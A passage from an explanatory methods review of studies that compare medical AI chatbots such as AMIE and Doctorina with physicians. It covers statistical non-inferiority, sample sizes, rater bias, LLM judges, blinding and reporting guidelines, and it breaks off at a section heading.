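A majority vote is a particularly poor way to catch mistakes that are easy to miss. Suppose a doctor or AI invents a fact, and each of three specialists independently has a 40% chance of noticing. At least two will notice in 35% of cases (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³), but at least one will notice in 78% (1 − 0.6³). Invented facts were one of the two points on which the specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians. Counting every case that any specialist flagged would produce more false alarms, but someone could then check the flagged cases.

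### Length and style

In 2023, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues compared a chatbot's replies with clinicians' replies to health questions on Reddit, and raters found the chatbot's more empathetic. This well-known result is based on single replies rather than conversations with patients, and the clinicians were writing to strangers on a public forum. Tu and colleagues cite it as consistent with their own findings but warn that the two studies' designs are too different for a direct comparison.

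AMIE's conversations have the same problem of length. The physician used 28 words to tell Patricia Wilson, an invented patient, what to do about her chest pain, while AMIE used about 200. A longer message can give the impression that more time was spent on the patient, and Tu and colleagues cite research in which patients were more satisfied with doctors who gave them more time.

Writing style can also reveal to raters whether a physician or the model wrote the replies. Patricia's physician typed "hyigh blood pressure", while AMIE wrote tidy paragraphs with an occasional word in capitals. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that such differences limited the blinding. Researchers can measure the problem by asking raters to guess the source. When Google's team did this in its later clinic study, the raters were right 59% of the time.

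AMIE used some of its extra length to explain what angina is and which tests Patricia would need, and the physician explained neither. If she were choosing between two chat services, the fuller answer would be an advantage. It is less relevant to a claim about doctors in general, because a doctor who types 28 words may say 200 aloud.

Researchers could give AMIE and the physicians the same word limit, but AMIE would then have to drop useful explanation. An editor could instead rewrite all the messages in one style, hiding who wrote them without changing the facts. Researchers could also have both sides speak instead of type. In the video study, AMIE kept its lead on the checklists but not on rapport, which is weak evidence that typing had inflated its lead in warmth more than its lead in content.

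A blinded rating also leaves out how people react when they know that they are dealing with an AI. To measure that, researchers can show different groups the same replies under true and false labels. These invented scores for empathy, out of 5, show how much it could matter:

| | Labelled as a physician's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's reply | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| AI's reply | 4.0 | 3.6 |

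If raters assume that every reply comes from a physician, they rate the AI's replies 0.6 higher than the physicians'. When the replies are correctly labelled, the gap falls to 0.2, although the text is the same. The 0.6 gap is better for judging the text, and the 0.2 gap is better for predicting how patients would feel about an openly labelled service. Reis and colleagues found that labels can also change how people describe their symptoms.

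### Language models as raters

Specialists are expensive, so researchers increasingly use LLMs as raters instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement between LLMs and experts in many settings, though agreement varied widely by task, scoring rule and model. It concluded that LLMs should complement expert raters, not replace them.

The kind of question makes a large difference. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician score 12 medical students who had each interviewed an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The first 55 items covered whether the student had obtained particular information, such as a detail of the family history. The other 19 covered whether the student had told the patient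 particular things about the diagnosis and plan.

| Ordinary kappa | History items | Explanation and plan items |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and physician | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Gemini and physician | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The models were very good at checking whether a student had asked something. On explanations and plans, their ratings agreed somewhat more with each other than with the physician's, and they gave students slightly higher scores (73% to 74%, against the physician's 69%). With only 12 students and one case, these differences are uncertain. Each item was marked only as present or absent, so the scores don't measure whether a student asked kindly.

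Because there was only one physician, we cannot tell whether a second would have agreed with the first more closely than the models did. In *DischargeSim* (2025), two clinicians chose the better of two AI-written conversations about going home from hospital in each of 49 cases. They agreed with each other 85.7% of the time (kappa 0.715), and the LLM judge agreed with them 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.591), a difference of about three cases.

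*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared each rater with the consensus of the others. GPT-5.4, a newer model, had a correlation of 0.76, which was in the upper part of the human range. Among all the models tested, the highest correlation with human ratings was 0.80 for empowering the patient and 0.70 for empathy, but only 0.60 for being explicit.

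A high correlation means that a model ranks conversations much as people do, but its scores can still be too high. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a set of Japanese medical dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave near-perfect scores to conversations written by a GPT model, while crowd workers gave the same conversations about 4 out of 5 for empathy. Inflated scores do not bias a comparison if the rater inflates both sides' scores equally.

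The greater danger is a rater that favours one side. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites 2023 research in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and its own answers. It also cites a 2025 study that found no bias towards length, so that bias may depend on the model or the instructions. Shuffling the order of the answers deals with position bias, and using another company's model as the rater should reduce self-preference. Yet Nolan and Burke tested their raters only on students, and *DischargeSim* and *EmplifAI* used only AI-written conversations, so a rater could pass all three tests and still be unfair when it compares an AI with a physician.

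Tu and colleagues compared AMIE's own ratings with those of the specialists. On four PACES items, AMIE matched the specialists' median preference about as often as an individual specialist did, even though each specialist had the advantage of contributing to that median. But AMIE might also have done well just by favouring its own consultations. If the specialists' median preference was for AMIE in 70% of cases, the physician in 10% and neither in 20%, a rater that always chose AMIE would match it 70% of the time. Guessing in those same proportions would match it only 54% of the time. The published chart includes random and proportional guessing for comparison, but not a rater that always chooses AMIE.

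### Whether the ratings predict anything for patients

King and Hoppe found strong and consistent evidence that patients are more satisfied with doctors who communicate well. In some studies, drawing patients out and giving them detailed information mattered more than expressions of caring. There was weaker evidence that patients of good communicators are more likely to remember and follow advice. Some studies linked good communication to lower blood pressure, better blood sugar or fewer headaches, while others found no effect. King and Hoppe call the evidence on health "suggestive but incomplete".

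King and Hoppe cite a Canadian study in which doctors with poor communication scores on their licensing exam later had more malpractice claims. OSCE-style ratings can therefore have some predictive value, at least for physicians.

The GMCPQ is less closely related to what a patient gains from a visit. Campbell and colleagues compared it with a questionnaire on enablement, which covers how much better patients feel able to understand and cope with their illness. The correlation was 0.31, so the two rankings share only about 10% of their variation (0.31²). They had expected a weak link because the questionnaires measure different things, but it means a patient can rate a doctor highly without feeling better able to cope.

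None of this research was about AI, and its findings may not extend to AI. A physician who responds to a patient's worry has probably noticed it and may also notice symptoms, so kind words may go with better care without causing it. AMIE's training rewarded the words directly. If the benefit comes from the physician's attention, AMIE could get the same rating without bringing the same benefit. AMIE's higher ratings should still mean a benefit to patients if a clear explanation helps them whoever gives it.

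Researchers could judge a consultation by testing what patients remember and do afterwards. King and Hoppe report that people retain advice best when it is simple, specific and partly repeated, and when the doctor checks that they have understood. On the PACES scale for explanations, the top mark goes to a "comprehensive" explanation. AMIE's 200 words of advice to Patricia Wilson suit that scale well, but Tu and colleagues did not test how much of the advice the actors could recall.

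## What "matched" and "surpassed" mean, and how far a result extends

Researchers compare one score for the AI with one for the physicians, and headline writers usually report that the AI "matched" or "surpassed" the physicians. Whether either claim is justified depends on how uncertain the difference between the scores is. Most studies account for the uncertainty that comes from using a sample of cases, but not for the uncertainty that comes from using a sample of physicians.

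### Four findings behind two words

Statisticians distinguish four findings using the 95% confidence interval for the gap, which is the AI's accuracy minus the physicians'. Equivalence and non-inferiority also need a margin, the largest gap researchers would consider unimportant. They have to set it before seeing the results. The table uses a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Finding | What the interval must do | Example |
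|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Include zero | −12 to 12 |
| Equivalence | Lie entirely between −5 and 5 | −3 to 4 |
| Non-inferiority | Have its lower limit above −5 | −3 to 9 |
| Superiority | Have its lower limit above zero | 2 to 14 |

The third row follows the rule in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022). *Through the looking glass* notes that equivalence trials typically use a slightly narrower 90% interval. One interval can support more than one finding. An interval from 1 to 4 shows that the AI is better than the physicians, but by too little to matter. An interval from −4 to −1 shows that it is worse but still non-inferior.

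Only superiority justifies "surpassed". Writers use "matched" for any of the other three, although a lack of significant difference is very weak evidence of a match. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support*, nine language models and three groups of physicians answered diagnostic questions about breast cancer. The models' average scores ranged from 2.35 to 3, and the attending physicians scored 2.81. None of the differences between models and physicians was significant, so counting that as a match would mean that the best and worst models both matched the same physicians.

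Researchers made this mistake long before LLMs. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, researchers claimed equivalence after merely finding no significant difference.

Non-inferiority is often the most useful finding for a clinic, because an AI that is cheaper or available at night may be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests choosing the margin by asking what is the smallest advantage for the established option that would still justify rejecting the new one. A margin of 5 percentage points means accepting up to one extra wrong diagnosis per 20 patients, which might be tolerable for rashes but not for chest pain. Without a margin, as in the AMIE disease-management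 study, "non-inferior" has no definite meaning.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes a non-inferiority analysis that the researchers specified in advance. They compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain, and the main analysis supported non-inferiority in all three phases. However, the model gave probabilities, while the specialists chose among four categories. When the researchers converted the model's probabilities to the same categories, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

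### How many cases a match takes

Suppose an AI and a group of physicians are each right in 75% of 98 cases. If the two sets of results are independent, the interval for the gap is

0 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 98), or about ±12 points.

The scores are identical, but the study cannot rule out that the AI is 12 points worse. The same caution applies to the non-significant differences in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Google's clinic study of AMIE.

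Ruling out a deficit of 5 points takes many more cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,180 cases a side

The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority if the AI is as accurate as the physicians. A 10-point margin would need only about 295 cases per group, so researchers on a small budget have a reason to choose a wide margin.

These figures treat the two sides as independent. When both sides answer the same cases, they usually get many of the same ones right or wrong, which makes the estimate of the gap more precise. If d is the share of cases in which exactly one side is right and g is the gap, the interval is g ± 1.96 × √((d − g²)/n). With 98 shared cases and d = 20%, the interval shrinks from ±12 points to ±9, and a 5-point margin needs about 630 cases. If the two sides' errors are unrelated, d is 37.5% and pairing does not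 narrow the interval.

Careless scoring makes non-inferiority easier to show. Suppose the physicians are right in 85% of cases and the AI in 75%, but the grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 15% of answers. The scores become 74.5% and 67.5%, so the 10-point gap shrinks to 7. The same errors would make superiority harder to show. Axelsson gives a similar warning about treatment trials, in which poor delivery of both treatments can hide a real difference between them.

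### Cases, physicians, raters and runs

The cases in a study are a sample, but so are the physicians, the raters and the AI's answers, because an LLM can respond differently each time it sees the same question. If these four sources of variation act independently, the variance of the gap is roughly

Var(gap) = V(cases)/n(cases) + V(physicians)/n(physicians) + V(raters)/n(raters) + V(runs)/n(runs)

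Each V is how much the gap varies from one case, physician, rater or complete run of the AI to the next, and each n is the number of cases, physicians, raters or runs in the study. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the total on either side of the gap.

The last term is the easiest to reduce, since researchers can run the AI again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that averaging repeated runs can make comparisons between two models much more precise. Researchers can't do the same with a physician, who would remember the case. Reruns also don't reduce the other terms. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that on a set of programming problems, correlations between a model's repeated scores on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. At those values, even endless reruns would narrow the interval by only 3% to 23%, because most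 of the variation comes from the problems.

Studies ignore the second term most often. The next table shows half the width of the 95% interval, in percentage points, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points for physicians' true accuracies and 50 points for the gap on single cases. It leaves out variation between raters and between runs.

| | 150 cases | 1,500 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
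| 4 physicians | 12.7 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 physicians | 9.1 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 100 physicians | 8.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

A study with 20 physicians and 150 cases gives a more precise estimate of how physicians in general perform than one with four physicians and 1,500 cases, because adding cases can't show what other physicians would have done. The first AMIE study, which divided its 159 scenarios among 20 physicians, was relatively strong in this respect.

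Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because two readers can interpret the same scan differently. Their multi-reader multi-case method estimates the variation between readers and between cases together. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, distinguish between results that apply to new cases seen by the same readers, to new readers seeing the same cases, and to new readers and new cases.

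Hillis and Schartz use the example of comparing two ways of viewing MRI scans for a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. For the result to apply to readers in general, a study with 80% power to detect a modest difference in accuracy needs 170 cases with six readers, or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases are not enough. If the result only needs to apply to the five readers studied, 126 cases are enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any conclusion about readers in general.

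Comparing AI with physicians is harder than comparing two kinds of scan. In the usual radiology study, each reader uses both kinds, so an unusually good reader raises both scores and much of the effect cancels out. In an AI study, a physician's skill affects only the physicians' score, so the AI's apparent lead depends partly on whether the study happened to recruit strong or weak doctors.

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites a comparison in which five physicians averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. This gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 82% for the average score of physicians like them. The researchers used their own small physician group as a rough guide to how hard the questions were, and did not design the comparison to show superiority or non-inferiority.

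### Doctorina and eight Polish physicians

Doctorina is a medical chatbot that combines several OpenAI models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eight physicians and four general-purpose models on 150 invented primary care patients. Clinicians from outside Doctorina's developer wrote the cases, choosing common diagnoses in proportion to their frequency in Polish health service data. OpenAI's o3 model played the patients by text, in Polish.

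The physicians were five specialists and three residents in family or internal medicine. Each had 30 patients in one session of about six hours, roughly 12 minutes per patient, and could not look anything up. The general-purpose models' only instruction was "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient."

| | Main diagnosis correct | Doctorina's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | – |
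| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 3.3 (−4.0 to 10.0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 8.0 (0.7 to 15.3) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 11.3 (2.7 to 19.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 15.3 (7.3 to 23.3) |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 25.0 (17.7 to 32.7) |

Nkansah and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the cases 10,000 times while keeping the same eight physicians. The interval in the last row therefore describes how these eight would compare with Doctorina on other cases of the same kind. They say so in the paper, but in the abstract they give the interval without this qualification.

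Doctorina's lead over individual physicians ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points. That range allows a rough estimate of the interval for physicians in general. Eight values from a bell curve typically span about 2.85 standard deviations, so a span of 40 points suggests a standard deviation of about 14. The interval is then

25 ± 2.36 × 14/√8, or about 13 to 37 points.

The multiplier is 2.36 instead of 1.96 because eight is a small sample. Resampling the eight physicians would not be a good substitute, because resampling a small number of groups tends to understate the uncertainty (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026).

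Even 13 to 37 is probably too narrow, because six of the eight physicians shared their 30 patients with a colleague, which makes their results less independent. A more cautious method calculates the interval from the five separate sets of 30 patients, where Doctorina's lead ranged from 10.0 to 46.7 points. The other three leads must average about 23 points to produce the overall 25, so the interval is at least as wide as 8 to 42, whatever their individual values.

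It is fair to say that Doctorina surpassed physicians like these under these conditions, but its lead could be small or very large. No interval accounts for the fact that the team found the physicians through direct professional contacts. The lead also depends on the scoring rule. When the team also gave credit for a main diagnosis that matched one of the accepted alternatives, Doctorina scored 97.3% and the physicians 85.0%, which halves the gap.

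#### Runs and reviewers

Doctorina went through the cases four times. The company's development lead identified two of the runs as coming from a different version of the software, and the team excluded them. Of the other two, the team used the one with fewer technical failures for the main result. Failures counted as wrong answers, so this choice may have favoured Doctorina, as Nkansah and colleagues acknowledge.

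The choice of run made little difference to the comparison with physicians, since Doctorina led by 23.7 points in the other run. It mattered more for the comparison with Claude Opus 5. Doctorina's lead of 8.0 points was statistically significant, but its lead of 6.7 points in the other run was not, because the interval (−0.7 to 14.0) included zero. Results for individual patients also changed more than the totals. The two runs differed by only two correct diagnoses overall, but 12 patients got a correct diagnosis only in the first run and 10 only in the second.

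The raters are a larger problem. A single reviewer usually scored each answer and could see whether it came from Doctorina or a physician. The team didn't record how many reviewers took part or how closely they agreed, so nobody can estimate the rater term in the formula. Other reviewers scored the four general-purpose models more than two months later, and one of them scored 104 of the 150 cases. Doctorina's lead over Kimi K3 is five cases, and small differences in what reviewers counted as the same diagnosis could explain all of it.

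The same model, o3, played the patients and was configured to act as Doctorina's doctor. A model may be unusually good at interpreting answers that it generated itself. This probably explains little of the lead over physicians, because Kimi K3, a model from a different company, did almost as well with the same simulated patients.

### The average, the best and the weakest physician

In the Polish study, Doctorina did better than each of the eight physicians on that physician's own patients, though the closest was only two diagnoses behind. Often an AI beats the physicians' average but does worse than at least one of them. *Artificial intelligence for the detection and classification of occupational pneumoconioses* reports that an AI was right in 95.4% of cases of dust-related lung disease, while three radiologists were right in 86.2%, 93.1% and 96.6%. The AI was 3.4 percentage points above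 their average and 1.2 points below the best.

For a health service, the average physician is usually the right comparison, because patients cannot all see the best one. A claim that AI exceeds what physicians can achieve requires a comparison with the best physician, measured on enough cases to separate skill from luck. If eight physicians were all truly 57% accurate and each saw 30 patients, chance alone would give the top scorer about 70% and the bottom scorer about 44%. Using the top scorer as the baseline would therefore understate the AI's relative performance, and using the bottom scorer would overstate it. Researchers can avoid this bias by identifying the best physician on one set of cases and comparing that person with the AI on another.

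An AI and a physician with the same average accuracy can make very different mistakes. Each could be right in 75 of 100 cases, but the AI might send home five people with heart attacks while the physician confuses one harmless rash with another. In the study of bleeding around the brain, the model gave false reassurance less often than the specialists because it was more cautious, but it also tended to raise too many alarms.

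When two sides make different mistakes, each may be useful as a check on the other. Doctorina alone was right in 17 cases and Kimi K3 alone in 12, so their similar scores came partly from different patients. In 19 of the 27 cases Doctorina got wrong, at least one of the other four models was right. All five AI systems missed the remaining eight. The physicians who saw those eight also missed seven, which could mean the cases were very hard or the answer key was wrong.

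### When the tested model is no longer in use

An AI system may change much more in a year than the physicians it was compared with. The consultations in the Polish study took place in May 2026, but the version of Doctorina it used ran mainly on OpenAI models from 2025. Researchers began planning *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* in October 2024 and published it in 2026. They added two chatbots that came out during the work. Microsoft's Copilot did not indicate which model it was using.

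A product's name doesn't fully identify what researchers tested. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* notes that the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time. A company can also change the instructions, search tool or safety rules without changing the model.

If an older model beat physicians on a test, a newer one probably will too, as Google's rerun of its disease-management cases suggests. But an update can improve a model's average performance while making one kind of answer worse, so safety findings need to be retested on the new model.

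Researchers can test each new version of an AI without hiring the physicians again if they keep the cases private, store the physicians' answers and run the new version on the same cases. Raters should then score the old and new answers together, because otherwise a change in the raters could look like a change in the AI's performance.

If a company compares each version only with the one before, small losses can add up. Suppose each test allows a deficit of 5 points. Version 2 could be 5 points worse than physicians and version 3 could be 5 points worse than version 2, so version 3 could be 10 points worse than physicians without failing either test. Axelsson describes the same problem in treatment trials, where a series of non-inferior replacements can become steadily worse.

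### Many outcomes and one plan

If an AI and physicians were equally good on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025. Real outcomes tend to overlap, as many of the specialists' ratings of AMIE did, so this correction is stricter than necessary.

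Nkansah and colleagues compared Doctorina with five alternatives on four outcomes and did not correct for making 20 comparisons. Doctorina's lead over physicians in diagnosis is so large that it would remain statistically significant after a correction, but its lead over Claude Opus 5 would not, because the uncorrected interval barely excludes zero.

Correcting for multiple comparisons protects against false claims of superiority, but it also makes non-significant results more common, so a team that reports "no significant difference" as a match can claim one more easily. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because the team has to rule out a deficit larger than a set margin instead of failing to find one.

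Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. For a comparison of AI and physicians, the plan should state the main outcome, the margin, the number of cases and physicians, and which run of the AI will count. Readers can then check whether the researchers changed any of these after seeing the scores.

The Polish study's protocol named two main outcomes, whether the correct diagnosis came first and whether it was in the top three, with a significance threshold of 0.025 for each. The reviewers' form did not record a ranked top three, so the team later kept only the first as a main outcome. Under the original, stricter threshold, the confidence interval for the model's lead over physicians would have been about 16 to 34 percentage points instead of 17.7 to 32.7. The result therefore did not depend on this change, though it might have in a closer comparison.

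### Developers and reporting guidelines

Six of the nine people who wrote the Polish paper have ties to Doctorina, including a co-founder and its clinical lead. Companies run many of these studies because they have the product, the money and a reason to do the work. Their involvement doesn't make the results false, but many choices they make in good faith, such as how long physicians get and what they may look up, can favour their product.

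The other four models also did well, which is somewhat reassuring because the company had no interest in making Kimi K3 look good. But anything that lowered the physicians' scores, such as fatigue after hours of typing, would increase the lead of all five AI systems. An independent observer watched the physicians' session, which helps ensure that the team followed its rules but cannot show whether the rules were fair. A stronger check would be for another group to repeat the test with new physicians.

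Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper should disclose, and many journals now require them, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). Three apply to studies of this kind. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers medical research on LLMs in general. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, which covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers diagnostic tests.

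| Does the checklist ask for this? | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the AI's answers | For closed models | Yes | No specific item |
| Agreement between raters | Yes | No specific item | No specific item |
| How researchers chose the sample size | No specific item | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence intervals or similar | No specific item | No specific item | Yes |
| Study protocol | Only for studies in healthcare settings | Yes | Yes |
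| Funding and commercial interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under TRIPOD-LLM, researchers should also report the model's name, version and last date of training, the raters' qualifications, and how they compared the AI with humans. The items on protocols and registration apply only when a study tests an LLM as part of clinical work. Researchers who use invented patients can therefore follow TRIPOD-LLM fully without reporting whether they had a protocol or registered the study.

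Before these guidelines existed, reporting was poor. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 chatbot studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries. Guidelines don't guarantee better reporting. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they often left out details of the model and the prompts. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the rows for sample size, registration, protocol, funding and commercial interests are blank.

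Full disclosure also doesn't make a study good, and Huo and colleagues stress that CHART is not a tool for judging quality. Nkansah and colleagues drew on TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI, and they report the excluded runs, the changed outcome and the missing records of reviewers. These disclosures make the study much easier to judge, but its weaknesses remain. Hillis and Schartz ask researchers to state whether their conclusions apply to other readers, other cases or both. None of the three checklists has a specific item on whether a result extends to physicians outside the study.

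## From test scores to the care of patients

A result can hold for new cases and new physicians and still describe only performance on a test. Long before LLMs existed, researchers used vignettes to measure the quality of physicians' work, and so they asked how well such tests predict real care.

### How well tests predict what physicians do

Researchers test whether vignettes measure real practice by comparing them with records of real visits and with reports from unannounced patient-actors. The actor books an ordinary appointment and afterwards notes what the physician asked, examined and prescribed. The physician has agreed to take part but doesn't know which patient is the actor. These visits are about as close as researchers can get to observing normal practice when they already know the patient's diagnosis.

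Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004) used all three methods, with the same checklist of good care, in *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, a study of 116 physicians at American primary care clinics. The physicians scored 73% with the actors, 68% on the vignettes and 63% by their records. The vignettes therefore gave a fair, slightly low estimate of the care these physicians gave. The records missed more, presumably because physicians don't write down everything they ask or explain.

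In rural India, vignettes made care look better than it was. *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea and Pneumonia in Rural India* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) covered 340 practitioners, most of whom had no medical degree. When actors posed as the parent of a sick child, the practitioners gave worse treatment than they had described in vignettes. The know-do gap is this difference between what clinicians know and what they do. A practitioner may know that a child with diarrhoea needs rehydration salts and still give an antibiotic because the parent expects one or selling it is profitable.

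A vignette score can thus be a good guide to practice in one place and a poor one in another. An AI system doesn't get tired or earn money from prescriptions, so some causes of the know-do gap don't apply to it. But it seldom treats anyone by itself, so a high vignette score is evidence only about its advice. The people who receive that advice also have a know-do gap. Clinicians may ignore the advice, and patients in the Oxford study often failed to pick out the right suggestion.

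The gap between records and practice matters whenever researchers compare an AI's output with physicians' notes. Suppose a physician does 73% of the items on a checklist but records only 63%, while an AI writes down everything it would do, which comes to 68%. The AI leads by five points in the written record, although the physician did more for the patient.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's team tried AMIE with real patients from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. The team released a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

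Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem, then presented possible diagnoses and, if the patient wanted them, next steps to raise at the appointment. A physician watched every chat live and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any mistakes. The clinician who then saw the patient received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but the team did not show it to the patient or the clinician.

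This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training. Halfway through the study, the replies became too slow, so the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 100 patients, 62 had appointments with fully qualified physicians, 26 with physicians still in training and 12 with nurse practitioners.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled at the practice | 1,452 |
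| Patients who agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Started the chat | 114 |
| Finished the chat | 100 |
| Finished the chat and attended the appointment | 98 |

The participants were not typical of the clinic's patients. They needed to have English as their main language, a laptop or desktop computer, and a single complaint that clinic staff had judged not to be an emergency. The team excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits in this period, but about half of the participants were under 50. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed much longer, because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to report.

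Of the 14 people who started a chat and didn't finish, 12 dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the study's rules. The other two had booked for one reason but wanted to talk about something else, which involved pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. GPs regularly see patients like these, whereas a patient-actor always has the problem that the researchers planned for.

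#### The diagnoses

Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and agreed on a final diagnosis. Two of them then looked for it on AMIE's list, accepting exact and very close matches.

| Final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients (of 98) | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% | 46% to 66% |
| In the top three | 73 | 75% | 66% to 83% |
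| Anywhere (up to seven entries) | 88 | 90% | 84% to 96% |

Two news reports chose different figures for the same 98 lists, and both figures are correct. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, gave the 90% figure, while Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* led with a match in "more than half of cases".

The clinicians have no such score because the final diagnosis came from a record they had largely written themselves. Scoring them against it would have meant scoring them against their own answers. The 90% is therefore not evidence that AMIE was better or worse than the clinicians at finding the diagnosis.

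AMIE's measured accuracy may also be somewhat too high. For 46 patients, a test such as a scan or a culture confirmed the final diagnosis. For the other 52, the diagnosis rested on the judgement of a clinician, who in many cases had read AMIE's list first. If the clinician adopted a mistake from that list, it could have been counted as a correct answer. AMIE did slightly better on the 52 than on the 46, but this is only weak evidence that such mistakes raised its score, because the difference was not significant and the 52 may have had easier problems. AMIE's accuracy also remained high in the 46 confirmed cases, so this effect cannot explain most of its success.

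#### The comparison with clinicians

The team took the clinicians' differential diagnoses and plans from the visit notes. For each patient, three physicians from a panel of eight rated these and AMIE's versions without being told which was which.

| Rating | P value | Better rated |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the differential diagnosis | 0.6 | No significant difference |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 0.1 | No significant difference |
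| Safety of the plan | 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Practicality of the plan | 0.003 | Clinicians |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 0.004 | Clinicians |

Yesil's summary that human doctors "still write better treatment plans" is right about practicality and cost, but the study did not find a difference in appropriateness or safety. It also did not show that the model and the doctors were equal on these two points, because the team set no non-inferiority margin. The result for appropriateness is particularly uncertain. The team corrected for having five ratings, in effect by multiplying each P value by five and capping it at 1. The P value of 1.0 for safety suggests that the published values include this correction. If so, the P value for appropriateness was about 0.02 before correction, and there may well be a real difference.

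The design fixed one fault of AMIE's earlier studies, which made physicians type. Here the clinicians saw patients in person or by video, as they usually do, and AMIE used the chat it was built for. The team called this a "fair" comparison of each side in its natural form. But the design also gave each side advantages unrelated to skill.

| Feature of the study | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses | Helps the clinicians |
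| Clinicians could examine the patient and read old records | Helps the clinicians |
| Clinicians' reasoning came from ordinary visit notes | Helps AMIE |
| The team cut the longer list to the length of the shorter one | Removes any credit for AMIE's extra diagnoses |

The first row is the most serious problem for deciding whether AMIE or the clinicians did better. AMIE worked alone, but the clinicians had its help, so their scores don't measure how well they would have done without it. Clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 returned questionnaires that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material, so the amount of help also varied.

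The second row probably explains much of the result on cost. A doctor who looks into a painful ear and sees an infection can treat it at once. A chatbot that can't look has to allow for other causes, so its plan will include more tests. The team made a similar argument and suggested that AMIE would do better with access to records and images. That is plausible but untested, and the study shows only that plans based on a chat were less practical than plans based on a visit.

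#### The blinding check

AMIE usually listed more diagnoses than the clinicians and laid out its plans differently, which would have identified it to the raters. The team shortened the lists and had Gemini 2.5 Pro put all the plans into one format, and people checked 270 of the reformatted plans for changes in meaning. The raters then guessed which version was AMIE's.

Raters guessed correctly in 59% of cases (95% interval 49% to 69%). Because they offered a guess in only 84% of cases, chance alone would give a correct answer in about 42% of all cases, rather than 50%. When they did guess, they were right about 70% of the time (59/84), clearly more often than chance would explain. The blinding was therefore an improvement on studies that leave the style untouched, but it was only partly successful.

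The eight raters were internists who also co-authored the paper. They may have favoured AMIE because they had worked on the project, or the clinicians because they were colleagues, so it's hard to say which side this helped.

#### What zero safety stops means

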